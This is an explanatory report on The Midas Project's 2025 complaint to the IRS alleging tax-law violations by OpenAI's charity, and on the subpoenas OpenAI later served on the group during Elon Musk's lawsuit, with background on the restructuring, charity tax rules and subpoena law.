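# The Midas Project's 2025 tax complaint against OpenAI and OpenAI's subpoenas of the group

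## OpenAI's charity, its restructuring plan and The Midas Project before July 2025

The Midas Project is a very small American nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In July 2025 it asked the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to examine whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken the rules for tax-exempt charities. OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2025 that charity still controlled a business with a reported value of $300 billion. A month after the complaint, OpenAI, which was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) to the group and its founder, Tyler Johnston.

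### How a charity came to control a business

Sam Altman, Musk and a group of researchers and engineers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk were co-chairs. The backers together pledged $1 billion, but according to OpenAI (2024) only $137 million arrived in cash, less than a third of it from Musk.

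The legal body they set up, OpenAI, Inc., is a 501(c)(3) charity, named after the section of the US tax code that exempts organisations from income tax because they serve charitable purposes and not private interests. Donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In exchange, the IRS requires the charity to operate exclusively for its exempt purposes and forbids it to pass its earnings to private individuals with an interest in it.

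The IRS oversees only the federal tax matters of a charity. State attorneys general are responsible for making sure that charitable assets go to charitable purposes, as the news site Local News Matters explained in its coverage of Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it incorporated, and California, because its headquarters are in San Francisco.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted, which they thought would take about $10 billion. A charity cannot offer investors a return, so OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could share in its profits up to a fixed multiple, and everything above that belonged to the charity. For first-round investors the multiple was 100, so a stake of $10 million could return at most $1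 billion. OpenAI negotiated the other caps with each investor and expected them to be lower in later rounds.

The charity's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's duty to its mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary at a time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

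### The plan of December 2024 and the change of May 2025

This arrangement lasted for five years and brought in billions of dollars, most notably from Microsoft. In a post on 27 December 2024, OpenAI said the arrangement had become an obstacle because investors at the scale the company now needed wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which would "run and control" the business. The charity would receive shares, valued by independent financial advisers, and would hire its own staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Fortune (2024) reported that the nonprofit would survive but no longer have a controlling role.

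A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter, they must also consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This duty is hard to enforce. Directors owe no direct duty to the people the public purpose is meant to help, and a court will accept how they balance these interests if the decision was informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over it, though in a listed company $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

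Critics were mainly concerned with who could enforce the company's public purpose. In April 2025 a group of legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees wrote to both attorneys general under the name Not for Private Gain (2025). They argued that the charity's directors owed a duty to the public under the existing structure, and that the attorneys general could enforce it. Under the new structure, they said, only shareholders could sue, and shareholders have every reason to favour profit over the public benefit. They were mostly right about the statute. The charity would itself have been a large shareholder and would presumably have met the 2% threshold for suing, so somebody with a public purpose could still have sued. But the charity would have had much less power as a minority shareholder than it had by running the company.

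OpenAI answered that the plan would produce one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. The letter's signatories replied that no amount of money would serve the charity's purpose as well as control over one of the world's leading AI companies.

On 5 May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, and ordinary stock would still replace the capped returns. Altman said the caps had suited a world in which one AGI project might dominate, but not a world with many. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, told reporters that the nonprofit would choose the new company's directors, who at first would probably be the same people who sat on its own board. He declined to say how large a stake the nonprofit would get (O'Brien and Beaty,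 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*).

Dropping the caps was a big change because the charity's main financial interest in the business was the right to everything above them. Its ordinary equity was only about 2%, according to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which relied on press reports from 2023. The right to everything above the caps would pay nothing if OpenAI became a moderately successful software company. It might have been worth an extraordinary amount if OpenAI achieved its goals, since the company had written in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Whether shares were a fair replacement depended on how many the charity would get, which the public did not know in the summer of 2025. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October,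 on terms it had negotiated with the two attorneys general.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He first sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court on 29 February 2024, withdrew that case, and filed a larger one in federal court on 5 August. By November it had grown to 26 claims, with xAI as a co-plaintiff and Microsoft among the defendants. The central claim was that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had persuaded Musk to donate by promising that OpenAI would put people ahead of profit, and had then used the charity to build a business. Musk also accused OpenAI and Microsoft of telling investors not to fund competitors, and accused OpenAI's directors of self-dealing, meaning transactions between the charity and companies in which they had a financial interest.

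Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have frozen the conversion until trial. On 10 February 2025, while the judge was considering the request, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer from a group of buyers to acquire all of its assets for $97.375 billion. News reports rounded this to $97.4 billion, and some described it as a bid for a controlling stake. OpenAI promptly gave the letter to the court, and its lawyers pointed out that Musk was offering to buy the charity's assets after arguing that they must not change hands.

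Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. Her decision, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), depended on whether Musk's gifts of more than $44 million had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money for the purpose for which he gave it. Musk had no contract or gift document, but he did have emails. In one from September 2017, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". OpenAI had evidence that Musk had himself considered turning it into a for-profit. The judge called the question a "toss-up", which did not meet the high standard for an injunction. She added that Musk's bid for OpenAI undermined his claim that the conversion would do him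 irreparable harm.

Although the judge refused to block OpenAI's conversion, she wrote that protecting a trust, if one existed, would be in the public interest. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a for-profit does serious and irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial on that claim. Joe Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, told Local News Matters that she evidently saw potential merit in the claim and wanted more evidence. In a statement about Musk's motives, OpenAI said, "This has always been about competition" (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*).

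The self-dealing claim failed for a different reason. Under California law, only the attorney general may bring such a claim, or, with the attorney general joined to the case, the charity itself, its current members, directors or officers, or someone the attorney general has authorised. Musk was none of these, so the order dismissed the claim without deciding whether self-dealing had taken place. The Midas Project would take a version of the same question to the IRS that July. In the spring the judge dismissed some of Musk's other claims and let the rest go forward to a trial in 2026, which kept open discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other and from outsiders.

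### The Midas Project

Johnston started The Midas Project in early 2024 and introduced it publicly that June. *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024) described a group that would use public advocacy to push AI companies to govern themselves better. Johnston had worked in animal advocacy, for The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, and he believed that the campaigning methods of such movements would carry over to AI. The group is named after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found he could no longer eat, a story it uses as a warning about powerful technology with badly chosen goals. It describes itself as pro-technology, and most of the people who take part in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers.

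In a funding appeal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects seek donors, Johnston wrote that he was the group's only full-time employee and that its work since that summer had cost less than $25,000. He had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. The largest institutional grant had been $31,000. The IRS had just approved the group as a 501(c)(3) charity, giving it the same tax status as the organisation it would later report. Johnston added that some funders had told him the work was hard to support because it was so adversarial and carried reputational and legal risks.

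The group's first campaign called on Cognition, a startup that makes autonomous coding agents, to test its products for dangerous capabilities. Cognition published an acceptable use policy, which fell well short of that request. Johnston conceded that the group did not have a strong record of changing companies' behavior. It had accomplished more as a monitor. It built a tool to track changes in AI companies' safety policies, and later a "Seoul Tracker" that assessed whether sixteen companies had kept the safety pledges they made at a 2024 summit in South Korea.

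In its first year, The Midas Project helped lead a petition accusing OpenAI of slowly abandoning its safety and nonprofit mission. While the restructuring was pending, Johnston also urged people to write to the two attorneys general. He did not expect them to block the restructuring, but he thought scrutiny might change its final terms.

### The OpenAI Files

On 18 June 2025, The Midas Project published its largest piece of work before the IRS complaint, *The OpenAI Files*, with the Tech Oversight Project, another watchdog. The interactive website gathers criticisms of OpenAI under four headings: the restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. Johnston had been collecting material for about a year. The Verge put the length at more than 50 pages and 10,000 words in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company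 works*.

According to The Tech Oversight Project's press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the two groups drew on over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, listed court complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters among the sources, and noted that much of the information had already appeared in the media. The site's most damaging quotations about Altman, from the former chief technology officer Mira Murati and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, come from an article in The Atlantic. The Files are therefore best read as a compilation, and on most points they are as reliable as the journalism they draw on.

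The Files charged that OpenAI planned to remove the limits on investors' returns, that it was doing so under pressure from investors, and that the nonprofit might keep control in name only. OpenAI's own announcements support the first charge and largely support the second, since they gave investors' demand for ordinary shares as a reason for the change. The third was a forecast, because OpenAI had not yet published the detailed terms. A board that appoints a company's directors can have a lot of power over the company or very little, depending on those terms.

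The section on conflicts of interest, which was closest to the later tax complaint, concerned board members who might have a personal interest in the restructuring they were overseeing. The two groups proposed remedies including careful vetting of leaders for such conflicts and binding commitments to share AI's benefits widely. OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment. The two groups declared at the foot of the site that they had received no funding, direction or help from Musk, xAI or any other competitor of OpenAI.

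## The complaint to the IRS in July 2025

The Midas Project filed its complaint with the IRS on 10 July 2025, three weeks after it published *The OpenAI Files*. The charges described below come from press reports and the group's posts on X, not from the filing itself. In one post, quoted in The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat* (2025), the group wrote that it had documented "abandoned safeguards, rife conflicts of interest, financial upside for the CEO" and possible misuse of charitable funds. Much of this was already in the Files. The new claim was that this conduct might violate federal tax law, in which case the OpenAI nonprofit could lose its tax exemption.

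### The tax rules

A charity may own a business, even a huge one, but there are limits on who may gain from the charity. Donald Summers, who runs a consultancy for nonprofits, told Fortune (2024) that nonprofits can be multibillion-dollar organisations with for-profit subsidiaries, though people wrongly picture them as soup kitchens.

Private inurement means that a charity's earnings or assets go to its insiders, such as directors or officers. The tax code bans it in any amount. A charity can still pay its insiders a salary or buy things from them, as long as it pays a fair amount.

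Private benefit is wider, covering an advantage to any private person, insider or not, that is more than incidental to the charity's purpose. In 1989 the US Tax Court upheld the IRS's refusal to exempt the American Campaign Academy, a school for campaign workers, because its graduates went to work almost entirely for Republican candidates. No insider had made money from the school, but the advantage to the party was enough to justify the refusal.

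A charity that runs a business in partnership with investors must also keep enough control to make the partnership serve its charitable purpose, because tax law treats the partnership's activities as partly the charity's own. The IRS explained this rule in a 1998 ruling on two imaginary hospital partnerships. In the first, the charity chose most of the governing board, the partnership agreement put community health ahead of profit, and the charity kept its tax exemption. In the second, the charity shared control equally with a for-profit company, the agreement did not put community health first, and the charity lost its exemption.

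Revoking an exemption is a drastic step, so in 1996 Congress added a penalty for insiders. It applies when a charity gives an insider more than it receives in return, which is called an excess benefit transaction. The insider must return the excess with interest and pay a tax of 25% of the excess. If the insider doesn't return it in time, a further tax of 200% of the excess applies. Directors who knowingly approve such a deal owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 per deal. The penalty also covers benefits provided through a subsidiary that the charity controls. This matters for OpenAI because any shares would come from the subsidiary.

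Here is a hypothetical example. A charity's subsidiary gives a director shares worth $10 billion in return for work worth $1 billion.

- The excess benefit is $10 billion − $1 billion = $9 billion.
- The first tax is 25% × $9 billion = $2.25 billion.
- If the director does not return the $9 billion in time, the second tax is 200% × $9 billion = $18 billion.

The director would then owe $20.25 billion in tax, about twice the value of the shares. But if the work was worth $10 billion, there would be no excess to tax.

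So a case like this would mostly be a dispute about valuation. The IRS presumes that a deal is fair if directors with no stake in it approved it in advance, relied on evidence of what comparable organisations pay, and recorded their reasons at the time. The IRS can still challenge the price, but only with evidence strong enough to outweigh the board's.

This is why a conflict of interest alone is not a breach for an organisation like OpenAI. It would be closer to one for a private foundation, a charity usually funded by one family or company, because the tax code bans most deals between a private foundation and its insiders, even at a fair price. Some commentators thought the restructuring had turned OpenAI's charity into a private foundation. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explained in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity, so the less strict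 rules apply.

### Altman's possible shares

Altman was chief executive of the business and sat on the charity's board. The Midas Project argued that this put him on both sides of a negotiation that might give him a stake in the restructured company. The group said that stake could be worth billions of dollars at OpenAI's $300 billion valuation (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI Faces IRS Scrutiny Over Sam Altman’s Alleged Tax Law Violations*).

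OpenAI replied that Altman had no direct equity in the company, and it had said earlier that it had made no decision about giving shares to its leaders. The word "direct" did not rule out stakes held through investment funds, but the reply was good on the main point, because nobody can receive an excess benefit from shares that have not been issued. The charge concerned a possible plan, which would have become a breach only if OpenAI had later given Altman more than his work was worth. Raising it early still made some sense, because a board that wants the presumption of fairness has to keep the interested person out of the decision before it approves the deal.

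OpenAI has reported that other insiders held "profits interests" in its for-profit side, which are rights to a share of future gains. In its Form 990 for 2022, the public return that tax-exempt organisations file each year, it said that four of the directors, officers and senior staff it listed held these interests, down from six in 2021 and nine in both 2019 and 2020. OpenAI did not name the holders in that disclosure or estimate what their interests had become worth. It put the liquidation value at zero on the day of each grant, which means the holders would have received nothing if the business had closed that day.

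A starting value of zero is normal for this kind of right and does not show whether the grants were generous. OpenAI also reported that a committee of disinterested directors set its executives' pay using data on comparable jobs, which covers two of the three steps a board must take to get the presumption. If the IRS wanted to examine past conduct, these grants were a more promising subject than Altman's equity, since he had no shares.

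### Altman's other investments

The complaint also covered Altman's personal stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI. Between them, The Shib Daily and Singh named the nuclear fusion company Helion, the biotechnology startup Retro Biosciences, the payments company Stripe, the chip startup Rain AI, and Reddit. The Midas Project said these investments could earn Altman hundreds of millions of dollars.

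The Verge, in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, described the portfolio listed in the Files as the two groups' "best guess". The overlaps with OpenAI's business ranged from partnerships already in place to potential acquisition talks, which might not lead to a deal.

To prove a breach, someone would have to show that OpenAI overpaid one of these companies or undercharged it, and that Altman gained as a result. If OpenAI pays Stripe the same fees as any other large customer, Altman's stake in Stripe does not matter for the excess benefit tax. The tax also applies to a company directly only when insiders own more than 35% of it. Below that, the IRS would have to trace the gain to Altman personally. None of the press reports described evidence about prices, and without it the charge is little more than a reason to investigate.

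In its returns for 2023 and 2024, both signed by Altman under penalty of perjury, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had engaged in an excess benefit transaction. It also answered "No" when asked about business transactions with its directors, its officers, or companies they controlled. But that second question covers only deals made by the charity itself, and OpenAI's commercial deals go through its subsidiaries. OpenAI could therefore truthfully answer "No" even if its subsidiaries did a great deal of business with companies in which Altman had invested.

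The best evidence would be the board's reviews of these deals. The House Oversight Committee (2026) understood that the board formed after Altman's brief removal in 2023 had created an audit committee to review such conflicts, but wrote that OpenAI had disclosed no details. OpenAI's description of its earlier practice is not very reassuring. Asked on its 2022 return how it monitors and enforces its conflicts policy, OpenAI answered that the board's secretary reminds directors and officers of the policy once a year and answers their questions.

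### The interests of other directors

The Midas Project named three more directors. Bret Taylor, the chair, co-founded Sierra, a startup worth $4.5 billion that reportedly resells OpenAI's models to businesses. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, an OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, owns data centres and stands to gain as AI companies need more computing power.

Sierra and Quora pay OpenAI, so the possible abuse would be a discount or another favour that ordinary customers do not get. The reports contained no evidence of one. The charge against Ogunlesi is even weaker because it did not depend on any deal between his firm and OpenAI. Almost anyone who owns data centres benefits when OpenAI grows, and the tax code does not bar directors from owning assets that become more valuable.

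I think these interests matter more for a different reason, which is that they affect who could approve a deal for somebody else.

The presumption of fairness is available only if the directors who approve a deal have no material financial interest that it affects and are not trading favours with the person who benefits. A director whose company depends on OpenAI's models may not want to fall out with OpenAI's chief executive. In its 2024 return, OpenAI counted eight of its nine voting directors as independent. The eight must have included Taylor and D'Angelo, since Altman, as a paid executive, could not qualify, and Ogunlesi did not join the board until 2025. But the form has its own definition of independence, and a director can meet it and still have a conflict over a particular vote.

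### Grants and credits

The group's accusation about grants was more specific and easier to check against OpenAI's tax returns. The Midas Project wrote that the nonprofit often makes grants "in the form of API credits", which are prepaid access to OpenAI's models. Such credits would create demand for the business and, in the group's words, "captive customers". Singh gave the example of NextGenAI, a $50 million programme that funds research at universities and hospitals and, according to the complaint, requires them to use OpenAI's tools.

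The charity's own grants do not fit this description well. OpenAI listed 22 grants for 2024, all in cash and worth $7.6 million in total. The largest went to an AI safety fund, and most of the others paid for university research on keeping advanced AI under control. The two grants it listed for 2022 were also in cash.

In the 2023 return, OpenAI wrote that it had provided over $15 million in grants and API credits to nonprofits and researchers, but it listed this among the things the charity had achieved "through its control of the OpenAI for-profit entities". The charity's own grants that year came to only $2.6 million. It is also hard to see how the charity could have paid for NextGenAI, which OpenAI launched in March 2025, without new money, since its total assets on paper at the end of 2024 were $14.7 million.

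If the business paid for the credits, the charge mostly fails as a claim about misused charitable funds, since companies often give away products to win customers. The remaining complaint is that OpenAI presented something that helped its sales as part of its charitable record. This charge was the one most clearly about past conduct, but judging by the tax returns, it was one of the weaker ones.

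### The safeguards

The Midas Project also said that OpenAI was preparing to drop safeguards it had described to the IRS in order to protect its exemption. The Shib Daily misreported this charge by listing "relinquishing managerial control" as one of the safeguards, which is the opposite of what OpenAI had reported.

In the 2022 return, OpenAI told the IRS that it had no written policy on joint ventures but had taken "extensive steps to safeguard its exempt status". It named four:

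- The charity kept control of the partnership that ran the business, through control of its general partner.
- The partnership agreement gave the charitable purpose priority over maximising profits for the other participants.
- The partnership could not do anything that would endanger the charity's exemption or go against its purpose.
- Contracts with the charity had to be on arm's-length terms, meaning terms that unrelated parties would accept, or on better terms for the charity.

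This wording closely follows the examples of safeguards in the IRS's instructions for Form 990. It describes how OpenAI worked in 2022, and calling it a promise slightly overstates it. OpenAI was free to change its structure, but it could not keep relying on safeguards it had removed.

The first safeguard looked likely to survive the restructuring in some form, because OpenAI had already said by July 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The Midas Project had identified a real change to the second, which was more at risk because the directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to put its purpose first.

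The change would not necessarily break tax law. The control rule exists because a partnership's activities count as the charity's own. A corporation is a separate taxpayer, and a charity can usually own shares in one without being held responsible for everything it does. Many charities own shares in purely profit-seeking companies. Once the business became a corporation, the more important tax question would be whether the charity received fair value for the rights it gave up, including its right to all profits above the caps. Nobody outside OpenAI could answer that in July. If the charity received too little, the difference would go to investors and employees, which could count as private benefit, or as inurement if the recipients were insiders.

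Singh quoted Johnston as saying that OpenAI had "actually admitted" to making restructuring decisions on behalf of investors. OpenAI had said that investors wanted ordinary shares. But a charity can accept investors' terms to raise money for its mission, and this is a tax problem only if the investors get more than a fair return for what they put in.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered the safeguards charge directly, but it had answered a similar one two months earlier. In April 2025 a coalition of civic and nonprofit leaders asked California's attorney general to act against OpenAI. Their *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* alleged, among other things, violations of OpenAI's federal tax-exempt status. In a letter to the attorney general dated 15 May, apparently in reply to that petition, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the petitioners' positions "lack both factual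 and legal grounding" and echoed those of competitors "who stand to gain from its downfall".

### Press coverage

The New York Post broke the story, and technology, finance and cryptocurrency sites largely repeated it over the next few days. Many made the complaint sound like government action. TipRanks' *OpenAI Hit With IRS Complaint Over Alleged Tax Violations* said OpenAI had been "shoved into IRS scrutiny". Singh's headline also said OpenAI faced "IRS scrutiny", and her article called the complaint a "suit". The Shib Daily, the official publication of the Shiba Inu cryptocurrency, presented the affair as an argument for decentralised blockchain projects.

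The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, had sent the IRS allegations against OpenAI. There was no lawsuit, and none of these articles reported that the IRS had opened an inquiry.

### What a complaint can lead to

Anyone can report a charity to the IRS using a short form, Form 13909. The complainant does not need to have lost anything or have any connection with the charity. The IRS normally sends a letter acknowledging the complaint, and its staff then decide whether the allegations justify an examination. The IRS examines well under 1% of exempt organisations' returns in a year.

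If the IRS examines a charity, it can close the case without changes, give written advice, negotiate an agreement, tax the insiders who received an excess benefit, or propose to revoke the exemption. The charity can appeal within the IRS and then go to court. Revocation is unlikely when the problem is one bad deal in an otherwise charitable organisation, because under its regulations the IRS must consider the size of the excess benefit against the charity's other work, and whether the charity has corrected the problem. The IRS also has no general power to stop a restructuring, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California were much better placed to do.

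The complainant will probably never learn which of these things happened. Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax information confidential, including whether the IRS is examining a particular taxpayer, and an IRS employee who deliberately discloses it commits a crime. The complainant has no right to an update and generally cannot sue to make the IRS act. The rule protects charities' reputations from false accusations, but it also prevents outsiders from distinguishing a complaint the IRS ignored from one that led to a long audit.

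Some outcomes of the complaint would become public. The IRS announces when it revokes a charity's exemption, and a charity must disclose in its Form 990 any excess benefit transaction it knows about. On 17 November 2025, four months after the complaint, Altman signed OpenAI's return for 2024, which reported no such transactions. OpenAI also changed its description of its mission in that return. In 2023 the mission had been to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the new return it was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety or financial return.

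## The subpoenas of August 2025

Forty days after The Midas Project filed its complaint, a man knocked on the door of Johnston's home in Oklahoma with two subpoenas from OpenAI. He was a process server, someone who delivers legal papers for a living, from the Oklahoma firm Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston was travelling in California and found out when his roommate texted him at 7:07 pm on 19 August 2025. He eventually received the papers by email, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. One subpoena was for the group and the other was for Johnston personally. Each was 15 pages long, and Johnston described them as identical.

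Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* wrongly puts the visit in October, the month when OpenAI completed its restructuring. The subpoenas became widely known that month, and NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received them.

### What OpenAI asked for

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later posted Johnston's subpoena on X. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, summarised it. Together with Field's article, the summary gives four main demands:

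- documents about any relationship with Musk or with Meta, the owner of Facebook;
- all of the group's funders, with the date and amount of each contribution;
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and about any actual or possible change to it;
- all documents about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company.

The summary describes the subpoena as mostly similar to one that OpenAI sent to Encode, an AI policy nonprofit. Kwon published all nine requests from the Encode subpoena in full. Five were only about links to Musk and other named parties, and a sixth was about bids for OpenAI. The request about funding asked for "documents sufficient to show" who the funders were, which means a list would be enough. The request about governance had no such limit and asked for "all Documents and Communications".

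For The Midas Project, the request about governance was the most intrusive because OpenAI's restructuring was a large part of its work that year. To write the Files, the group had spoken in confidence with former OpenAI employees and other people close to the company. Until 2024, OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, with their equity at stake, so some of these sources had good reason to want their names kept from the company. The group had also organised an open letter asking OpenAI to be transparent about the restructuring. More than 10,000 people signed it, and the correspondence about it contained private information about them. Read literally, the request also covered drafts of the IRS complaint and any reply from the IRS, which the IRS itself would have had to keep secret.

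The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that OpenAI had demanded the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former employees. Johnston's own post was more careful, saying that the demand was "practically speaking" for a list of everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring. That was a fair description of its effect, since a demand for communications about OpenAI's structure would include emails to journalists on the subject.

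### Whether the demands were relevant

These were non-party subpoenas, since neither Johnston nor his group was a party to Musk's lawsuit. In a federal case, a party's lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking the judge first, so OpenAI did not need a judge's approval before sending its demands to Johnston. A recipient can seek protection from the court after being served.

The information a subpoena demands must be relevant to a claim or defence in the case. This is easy to satisfy, because a document can be relevant without proving anything by itself. Since 2015 the subpoena must also be proportional to the needs of the case. Law360's *Does Rule 45 Protect Nonparties From Undue Burden?* (2018) explained that this requirement adds to the older protections for nonparties in Rule 45, the federal rule on subpoenas, and that courts apply those protections inconsistently.

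OpenAI had a decent argument for asking about Musk. In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of "continued attacks" on the company, including a "fake takeover bid", and asked the court to stop them. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims proceed that August (TRT World, *Musk seeks to block OpenAI from accessing Meta docs in legal fight*, 2025). If Musk had secretly paid a watchdog to attack OpenAI, the payments would have been evidence for those claims.

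OpenAI had some reason to ask about all the funders. It maintains that Musk has run a smear campaign through intermediaries. If so, a question about Musk alone could miss money that came through them, and a list of donors would help OpenAI identify them. But OpenAI could have asked only about large donors, or started with Musk's own records, since he was already a party to the case.

The subpoenas' main weakness was that nothing connected Musk to The Midas Project. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later helped with the Not for Private Gain letter, accepted that OpenAI could ask outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were narrow and well founded, but he thought these were neither. OpenAI's only apparent reason for suspicion was that the groups opposed the restructuring, which many people did for their own reasons.

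Johnston told Field that OpenAI could have looked up the group's Form 990 and seen that it brought in less than $75,000 the year before. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he said. The form would have shown that Musk could not have given much that year, but not whether he gave anything, because charities like The Midas Project do not have to publish their donors' names.

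James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, went further than Page. He told Field it was "really hard" to see how the question of whether Musk had funded nonprofits to attack OpenAI was relevant to the lawsuit, especially when the links were speculative. Page's position seems closer to the law, because the counterclaims were about Musk's attacks on OpenAI and the bar for relevance is low.

The request about governance is much harder to defend. OpenAI already had its own records of how it was run and what it planned to change, and the narrower requests covered any dealings the group had with Musk. The governance request added the group's dealings with everyone else, which have little to do with whether Musk harassed OpenAI or whether OpenAI betrayed Musk.

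### The burden, and who pays for it

Rule 45 requires a lawyer who sends a subpoena to take reasonable steps to avoid putting an undue burden or expense on the recipient. The question about Musk's money put almost no burden on Johnston. By his account the answer was no, and he wrote that he would have been happy to reply "man I wish". The request about governance would have required the group's only employee to search his emails, texts and files for material on one of the group's main subjects, and a lawyer to review the results.

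Grimmelmann said the nonprofits would run up equally large legal fees whether they complied or asked a court to quash, or cancel, the subpoena. A cheaper option was to send the other side a written objection. According to Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*, an objection is due within 14 days of service or by the subpoena's own deadline, whichever comes first. If service took place on 19 August, Johnston had until 2 September at the latest. After objecting, the recipient does not have to hand over anything unless a court orders it, and it is up to the side that wants the documents to go to court, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's guide to subpoenas.

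To enforce the subpoenas, OpenAI would have filed a motion to compel, probably in Oklahoma rather than California. A subpoena can require someone to produce documents only within 100 miles of where they live, work or regularly do business, according to the rule text published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The motion goes to the federal court for that area, which can sometimes transfer it to the judge handling the main case. If the recipient asks in time, the local court must quash or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, demands protected information or allows too little time to comply.

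A court that orders an outsider to comply despite their objection must also protect them from significant expense, according to the text of the rule reproduced by CustomsMobile. According to guidance on the U.S. Courts website, many judges count the labour of finding and reviewing documents as an expense, which may include some lawyers' fees. But this protection technically starts only after the recipient has objected and the other side has asked a court to step in, so a small group that simply obeys the subpoena may have to pay for everything itself. Grimmelmann said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover the nonprofits' legal fees.

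### The privacy of donors and allies

The First Amendment to the US Constitution partly protects associations from having to reveal their private records. The Supreme Court established this in 1958, when it stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. People who expect exposure and retaliation are less likely to join a group or give it money.

The protection can also apply when a private company like OpenAI demands documents in a lawsuit, because a court order to hand them over is government action. The most useful precedent for the nonprofits is *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, a 2010 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California. Couples challenging the state's ban on same-sex marriage had demanded internal messages from the campaign for the ban. The court blocked the demand, holding that a party seeking such messages must make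 a carefully tailored request for highly relevant information that it cannot get elsewhere. thezvi cited this case against OpenAI's similar requests to Encode. Oklahoma is under a different appeals court, whose test weighs similar factors.

A narrow question about payments from Musk could probably pass a test like this if OpenAI had some evidence for its suspicion. A demand to name every donor would be less likely to pass. The group's private discussions about how to campaign against the restructuring are close to what the court protected in *Perry*.

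The Supreme Court has since strengthened the protection for donors. On 29 April 2026 it ruled unanimously for First Choice, a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres whose donor information New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed. *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026) explained that the subpoena injured the organisation as soon as it was issued, even before a court enforced it, because it would deter donors. This supports the complaint that OpenAI's demands did harm even if nobody obeyed them. But the ruling came eight months too late to help Johnston, and it concerned a state official's demand, so it is not clear how far it applies to a company's subpoena in a private lawsuit.

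### The magistrate judge's rulings

Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson handled disputes over evidence in Musk's lawsuit. In July 2025 he ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's brief removal as chief executive and granted Musk's request for evidence about Altman's and Brockman's alleged conflicts of interest, as MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reported.

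The court had also allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's bid for the company. OpenAI subpoenaed Meta for this evidence in June, Meta objected in July, and OpenAI asked for a court order in August, according to *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid*. Fortune (2025) reported Meta's reply that it had not joined the bid and that OpenAI should ask the companies that had. Musk's lawyers also asked the judge to stop the demand.

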